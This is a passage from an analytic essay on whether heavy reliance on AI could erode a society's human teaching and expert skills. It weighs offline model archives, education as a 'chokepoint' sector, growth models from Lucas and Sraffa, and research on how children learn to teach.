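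Distrust needn't cover every system or subject. A country might reject an AI's advice on running hospitals and still let it teach multiplication, which any adult can check. The country could also compare answers from several developers' models, although models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. Models from before the problem began would also be useful, if somebody had kept them.

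### If AI is unavailable

A country can prepare for losing access to AI by keeping copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick. Running it for eight hours on a computer that draws 500 watts uses four kilowatt-hours, which a few solar panels could supply in a day.

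Keeping the computers working is harder. A school could store spare machines, but they would age, and few countries can make advanced chips. The software also has to work on whatever machines are left. Stored models are therefore a good safeguard if a supplier withdraws its service or there are a few years of disruption, but not if the computer industry collapses for decades.

A stored model also keeps the errors it had when it was saved, and it has no information about later diseases or equipment. But if it stays offline, nobody can change it remotely, so experts can spend years testing it. This testing would work best while there are still radiologists who learned without AI. Storing models from several developers would reduce the risk that all the stored models have the same hidden flaw.

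Older kinds of archive last longer but respond less to the learner, or not at all:

| What is stored | What it needs | What it teaches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry shelves, people who can read the language | Facts, theory, worked examples | Whatever the author left out |
| Recorded lessons | Electricity, working players, fresh copies | How an expert moves and explains | Feel, and the learner's own mistakes |
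| Offline AI model | Electricity, computers, maintenance | Explanations, questions, feedback on written work | Feel, and anything recent |
| Tools and samples of work | Space, good labels | What good and bad results look like | How the maker got there |

Sugita's Dutch book was 37 years old when he compared it with a body, and some fencing manuals are still readable after six centuries. No one knows whether a computer file will be usable after six centuries. Books also need less upkeep than computer files, so it makes sense to keep printed textbooks even where a stored model contains the same information.

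None of these archives fully records the feel of a job. Crabtree writes that, for one way of striking a flake from stone, nobody can specify the force in advance because it depends on the stone and the size of the flake. A video of a surgeon shows where the needle goes but not how hard the surgeon pulls. Sensors can record some of this. Talaga discusses a proposal to preserve bodily skills digitally and a project that uses computer modelling to re-enact ancient Confucian rites. He sees a strong case for relying mainly on living practitioners because they can adapt a skill to new circumstances.

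Archives could be more useful if they included failures. Museums display the best finished spearheads, but Crabtree learned from unfinished ones how to support the tip. A radiology archive could keep trainees' wrong readings along with their supervisors' corrections, and a teaching archive could keep pupils' wrong answers and the plans that teachers rewrote after a lesson went badly. Schools and hospitals produce this material every day and throw most of it away.

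A country could test its archive while it still had experts. It might give twenty medical graduates only the stored books, images and models to learn from for a year, then have experienced radiologists test them on X-rays they had never seen. The graduates' mistakes would show what the archive was missing, and the radiologists could still add it.

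## Is education a special chokepoint?

A country could build and test an archive for many skills besides radiology, from running a power grid to making microchips. If it couldn't afford to protect them all, the five-step argument implies that it should protect teaching first, because people need teaching to recover the other skills. That would make education a chokepoint, a sector that every other sector needs in order to rebuild and that has no adequate substitute. But a modern society would also struggle to rebuild without electricity, machine tools or computers.

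### Five tests

Education would be a special chokepoint if it met these conditions better than other sectors do:

1. It takes education to produce more education.
2. Every other sector needs education in order to rebuild.
3. Nothing else can adequately replace it.
4. A society takes longer to rebuild it than to lose it.
5. People don't notice the loss until they need what they have lost.

The table gives rough judgements for education and three other sectors:

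| Test | Education | Electricity | Machine tools | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs itself | Yes, unless people learn without teachers | Yes, but some plants can start alone | Yes, but crude tools can make better ones | Yes, for modern chips |
| Other sectors need it | Yes, once their skilled people have gone | Yes, nearly all | Yes, for the machines they use | Yes, in their present form |
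| No substitute | Depends on the skill | Yes, on a large scale | Hand tools can do some of the work, slowly | Older computers or clerks can do some of the work |
| Slower to rebuild than to lose | Only for skills with long apprenticeships | Yes, especially after physical damage | Yes, after physical damage | Yes, after physical damage |
| Loss goes unnoticed | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A few surviving teachers could restart education much as operators restart a power grid after a total blackout. Power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls, so operators first start plants that need no outside supply, such as hydroelectric dams, and use these to start the rest. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning, but teachers might need decades to restart education.

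Lathes and milling machines make parts for other machines of their kind, and the new machines can be more accurate than the old ones. In 1840 the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described how to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. Workers rub three rough plates together in pairs and scrape off the high spots. Two plates could fit each other while one bulged and the other was hollow, but three plates fit in every pairing only if all are flat. Teaching usually loses some accuracy each time a skill is passed on, but it can gain accuracy where learners can check their work against something other than the teacher, as Crabtree checked his spearheads against the originals.

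Computing is more concentrated than education. Engineers need computers to design modern chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes almost all the machines that print the most advanced ones. Schoolteachers are spread across the world, so no single accident could remove them all. But they could all lose the same skill if they adopted similar AI tools.

The best argument that education is a special chokepoint is that other sectors depend on it more than it depends on them. Cambodian teachers held classes in the open air without electricity, but nobody can run a power station without knowing how. However, a power station can run for years without anyone teaching new engineers, as long as its current ones keep working, while most of the economy can't go a day without power.

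Comparing the time to rebuild with the time to lose can be misleading. A power grid that fails in seconds and returns overnight takes far longer to restore than to lose, but the outage is short. Teaching would take about thirty years to disappear through retirement, so in the earlier illustrations only the slow training, which needed 42 years to grow a hundredfold, takes longer to rebuild than to lose. How long people must go without a skill or service is a better measure of the harm, and for some expert skills that could be decades.

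A school looks normal even when its teachers can no longer plan a lesson without AI, so the loss is harder to notice than a blackout. The loss of other rarely used skills is also hard to notice. A grid operator may work for thirty years without restarting a dead grid, and a country that imports its machine tools may not notice when its last toolmakers retire.

### Skill as an input to skill

Economists have a standard equation for the idea that it takes skill to produce skill. It comes from the Uzawa–Lucas model, which Robert Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), adapted from earlier work by Hirofumi Uzawa to explain long-run economic growth:

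dh/dt = B(1 − u)h

- h is a worker's skill, or human capital. A worker with twice the skill produces as much as two workers.
- dh/dt is how fast skill increases.
- u is the share of their time that people spend producing things, so 1 − u is the share they spend learning.
- B is how effective learning is. It equals the growth rate of skill when people do nothing but learn.

Suppose B is 10% a year and people spend a fifth of their time learning. Skill, h, then grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years, whatever level it starts from. The yearly gain shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero nobody learns anything however hard they study. The rebuilding formula has the same property.

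Lucas begins with a more general version, in which growth depends on h raised to a power, ζ. The equation above is the case where ζ = 1. The next table shows how ζ affects recovery. In each row, skill would grow by 10% a year at its former level but starts at 1% or 0.01% of that level.

| ζ | Years to recover from 1% | Years to recover from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 | 46 | 92 |
| 2 | 990 | About 100,000 |

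How much skill survives hardly matters if ζ is 0.5, but a severe loss is practically permanent if ζ is 2. Huang and Vishnoi's equations behave like ζ = 1 when skill is low, and Battu's illustration behaves like ζ = 2.

Lucas sets aside values of ζ below 1 because skill could not then drive growth indefinitely, and he notes that ζ = 1 is consistent with data on individuals' earnings. These are reasonable grounds for a model of a growing economy with working schools, but they give little idea of what would happen in a country that had lost nearly all of a skill.

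The equation also contains no teachers, although Lucas calls the accumulation of human capital "a social activity", unlike the accumulation of machines. He points out that the equation can describe a family over several generations only if each new member starts with a fixed proportion of the skill that older members have reached. The model therefore assumes that older people keep passing on the same share of their skill, an assumption that would fail if the five-step argument is right.

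If skill grows by 2% a year over a thirty-year career, people retire with about 1.8 times the skill they started with. Each generation can therefore start at 55% of its elders' final level and still match them by retirement. If worse teaching reduced the starting level to 40%, each generation would retire with about 27% less skill than the one before.

People could make up for this by spending about 31% of their time learning instead of 20%. AI might make that possible by doing more of the work, provided people still had a reason to learn.

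### Sraffa's basic goods

The economist Piero Sraffa precisely defined the wider kind of dependence, in which every sector needs the same input. In *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960), he called a good "basic" if it is used, directly or indirectly, to produce all others. Bread is used indirectly to produce cars, for example, if steelworkers eat it. Producers use non-basic goods in only a limited number of processes or in none (Roncaglia 2009).

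Kurz (2006) reproduces an example from Sraffa's papers, of an economy that makes just enough to keep itself going:

| Industry | Tools used | Raw materials used | Food used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Raw materials | 5 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Food | 10 | 6 | 11 | 35 |
| Total used | 17 | 28 | 35 | |

The food column includes what the workers eat. The economy uses up everything it makes, and all three goods are basic. If it ran out of any one of them, all production would stop.

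We could add training as a fourth industry. Some skilled workers retire every year, and the economy has to replace them just as it replaces worn-out tools. Training uses skilled people and supplies them to every industry, so it counts as basic. Sraffa took a similar view of the goods workers need to live on. His later equations leave these goods out of the inputs for convenience, but *Essays on the Prelude to the Critique of Economic Theory* (Bracci, 2022) quotes his comment that "necessaries however are essentially basic".

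Being basic doesn't make training special, though, because food and electricity are basic too. Not every kind of training is basic, either. Nearly every industry needs people who can read, but very few need harpists.

The definition also leaves out substitutes and time. Each industry in the example has one fixed recipe, so the example can't show whether a book could replace a teacher. A missing input stops production immediately there, but if an economy stopped all training and 3.3% of its skilled people retired each year, as in the earlier workforce, it would still have about 97% of them a year later.

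### How societies absorbed earlier technologies

*The Recovery Mechanism* (Fan, 2026) makes the historical case for education's special role. In Fan's account, a new technology displaces workers, many of them suffer, and education eventually prepares later generations for different work. Early steam-powered factories needed only children to tend the machines. More complex machines needed engineers and machinists, and General Electric began to require a high school diploma from its apprentices. Schools also adjusted what they taught, moving mathematics lessons from computation towards concepts and problem-solving after calculators arrived. Fan argues that economists who study this history rarely state their assumption that education will stay intact.

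This history is good evidence that many sectors rely on education when they change, but weaker evidence about relearning lost skills, because schools were spreading skills that some people already had and none of the earlier technologies had taken over most of the teaching. Fan also overstates the case by calling education the mechanism of adaptation "every single time". Some adjustments took three generations, long enough for wages and laws to change and for people to move.

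Fan thinks AI may break the pattern, but for a different reason from the five-step argument. Fan worries that students skip the hard thinking through which they learn, even when they have an excellent teacher. Earlier technologies mostly took over simpler tasks, so schools could respond by teaching harder ones. But when Anthropic analysed 574,740 student conversations with its AI, Claude, it classified about 40% as creating something and 30% as analysing, and only 2% as remembering.

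These percentages describe what students asked for, and Fan acknowledges that they don't show what students learned. Fan also cites a trial with 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no significant difference to how much they learned.

If Fan is right, the chokepoint is the learners' effort, and more teachers alone wouldn't help much. But a crisis in which AI fails or a country stops using it would force students to do the hard thinking themselves again, though it wouldn't replace missing teachers. Fan's concern matters most before a crisis, because it affects how many capable people there will be when one begins.

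By the end of the essay, Fan is more hopeful and suggests that education could move up once more, towards judgement about which problems are worth solving. That might help people work with AI, but they would still need the older skills to manage without it.

### Can almost anyone teach?

Teaching would be very hard to lose if it came naturally to people. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely propose in *Natural pedagogy* that human communication is adapted to passing on general knowledge, and that babies come prepared to receive it. When an adult makes eye contact and speaks in the sing-song voice people use with babies, the baby expects to learn something. In *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (2011), they add that this system is probably unique to humans.

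Children begin to teach early too. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes research in which children as young as three showed others how to play games. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) reports that three-year-olds in industrialised countries mostly demonstrate and give short commands, and that by five or six they explain more and adapt to what the learner understands.

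Even so, Brandl and colleagues doubt that people have an instinct for teaching. They point out that babies don't consistently prefer direct eye contact, and that many animals that never teach also notice it. They argue that children learn to teach by being around people who teach, using general abilities such as attention and self-control. In a study of American children aged three and a half to five and a half, these abilities were better predictors of how well a child taught a board game than the ability to understand other people's thoughts. On this account, children who had never seen anyone teach would barely be able to teach.

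AI tutors are unlikely to produce such children, because parents and older siblings also teach, by pointing at things, giving instructions and asking a child to fetch a spoon. Children would stop seeing people teach only if a society delegated their upbringing as well as their schooling.

The way people teach could change more easily. Among Quechua families in Peru and Maya families in Guatemala, caregivers with more schooling explain more in words and take charge more, as teachers do. In rural Vanuatu, where children learn by joining in adults' work, children up to about age eight taught a game mainly through participation and short commands. None of these studies involved AI, but people who grow up with AI tutors may likewise copy the tutors' hints and questions when they teach. This would be reassuring if the tutors were good.

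How universal teaching looks also depends on what counts as teaching, a long-running dispute that Michelle Kline takes up in *How to learn about teaching* (2015). The blog post *taxonomies for teaching and learning* (2014) gives Kline's definition as "behavior that evolved to facilitate learning in others". This definition includes letting a child watch closely or try something, as well as explaining and correcting. It also includes a radiologist letting a trainee look over her shoulder because it helps him learn, and nearly anyone who can do a job can teach in that way.

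Good teachers also check what a learner has understood, and this seems to come less naturally. In research that Brandl and colleagues review, one young child said, "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!" In Vanuatu, most children up to the age of 11 reasoned the same way. A society could forget why so many pupils think 0.35 is larger than 0.8, even though it would probably never forget how to demonstrate and explain.

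### Learning with little instruction

Children in some societies learn a great deal with very little instruction. Brandl and colleagues report that Tsimane children under four, in lowland Bolivia, are spoken to for less than a minute per daylight hour. Hadza and BaYaka children, who live in African hunter-gatherer societies, learn more from other children's teaching than from adults'. These children have a lot to learn, and *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* argues that people who hadn't learned enough about their surroundings by early adulthood ran a higher risk of starving or meeting a predator. People can therefore pass on a large body of knowledge without schools.

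But these children grow up among adults who do the work. Chabu children in Ethiopia go on hunting trips, where adults answer their questions, tease them about mistakes and correct them. Adults also give them carcasses to practise butchering. If AI read all the X-rays in a country, young people there would have no radiologists to watch.

Foragers also teach more actively when a skill is complex, such as spear hunting, or when the reasons behind something are hard to see, as with social norms. *Natural pedagogy* similarly links teaching to knowledge that people can hardly acquire by watching alone. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* explains Csibra and Gergely's theory that human teaching evolved because culture had become full of such knowledge. For example, a trainee can watch a radiologist read an X-ray without seeing what the radiologist notices in it.

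### Practitioners may matter more than schools

Practitioners are just as important in modern workplaces, where juniors learn much of their work from senior colleagues. Surgery could survive a serious decline in schoolteaching if surgeons keep operating and let juniors help, but even excellent schools won't preserve it if surgeons stop operating. The American wartime courses also depended on people who already knew the job.

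Defenders of the five-step argument can correctly reply that these practitioners are also part of human teaching capacity, but this changes the claim. If each occupation passes on its own skills, recovery has hundreds of small bottlenecks instead of one large one, and AI will affect each occupation differently. For example, plumbers may still be training apprentices long after radiologists have stopped training new radiologists.

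Schools still matter to all these occupations because apprentices arrive with knowledge their employers didn't teach them. A trainee radiologist already knows anatomy and some physics. Without schools and universities, experts would have to spend some of their limited time teaching these subjects and could train fewer people.

### Adults who stay in schools

Even if AI taught every lesson, parents would still need schools to look after their children while they work. Learners also seem to need structure and human contact. Fan infers this from the free online university courses of the early 2010s, which only 3 to 5% of students completed. Schools would therefore probably keep employing many adults, and a country could rebuild human teaching with them. They would already know how to manage a room of thirty children, which many new teachers find difficult.

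But they might get little practice at explaining anything, like the helpers in Robinson and colleagues' reading trial. Alpha School, a chain of private schools in the United States, employs adults as "guides" who motivate pupils while software teaches the academic subjects. A guide who had to teach fractions without the software would know the pupils well but might not know how they misunderstand fractions. Training that guide should still take less time than training a beginner.

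The need for childcare also protects only the education of children. Universities and hospitals have no similar reason to keep people who used to teach adults.

### Schooling, teacher training and apprenticeship

General schooling matters most widely, since almost every sector needs people who can read and calculate. It is also the hardest kind of education to lose. Most educated adults could teach a child to read, old textbooks would help them, and parents want schools to stay open. Even Cambodia reopened its schools quickly after 1979.

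Teacher training looks more like a chokepoint because so few people do it. The hypothetical workforce of 3,000 teachers needs a hundred new ones a year. If training takes a year and each trainer can take twenty students, five trainers supply the whole system. But the best of the 3,000 teachers could replace them, so losing the trainers becomes serious only when few good teachers remain. The number of teachers might then recover long before the quality of teaching did, as in Cambodia.

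Expert apprenticeship comes closest to a chokepoint. Few people can teach an expert skill, learners often can't see what the expert is doing, and each round of training takes years. Its decline can also go unnoticed as long as AI does the work well. But apprenticeship in any one occupation usually isn't important to every other sector. For example, a country without radiologists can still train electricians.

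The exceptions are occupations that keep basic industries running. Grid engineers are an input to electricity, which is an input to nearly everything, so their training is basic in Sraffa's sense. The same reasoning applies to training people who maintain water systems or build machine tools, but probably not to training tax advisers.

Suppose AI had run a country's power grid for thirty years and then failed. The country could lose power with nobody left who knew how to restore it, and any stored AI tutor would need electricity too. A paid reserve of instructors would therefore do more good concentrated in a few occupations like grid operation than spread evenly across every profession.
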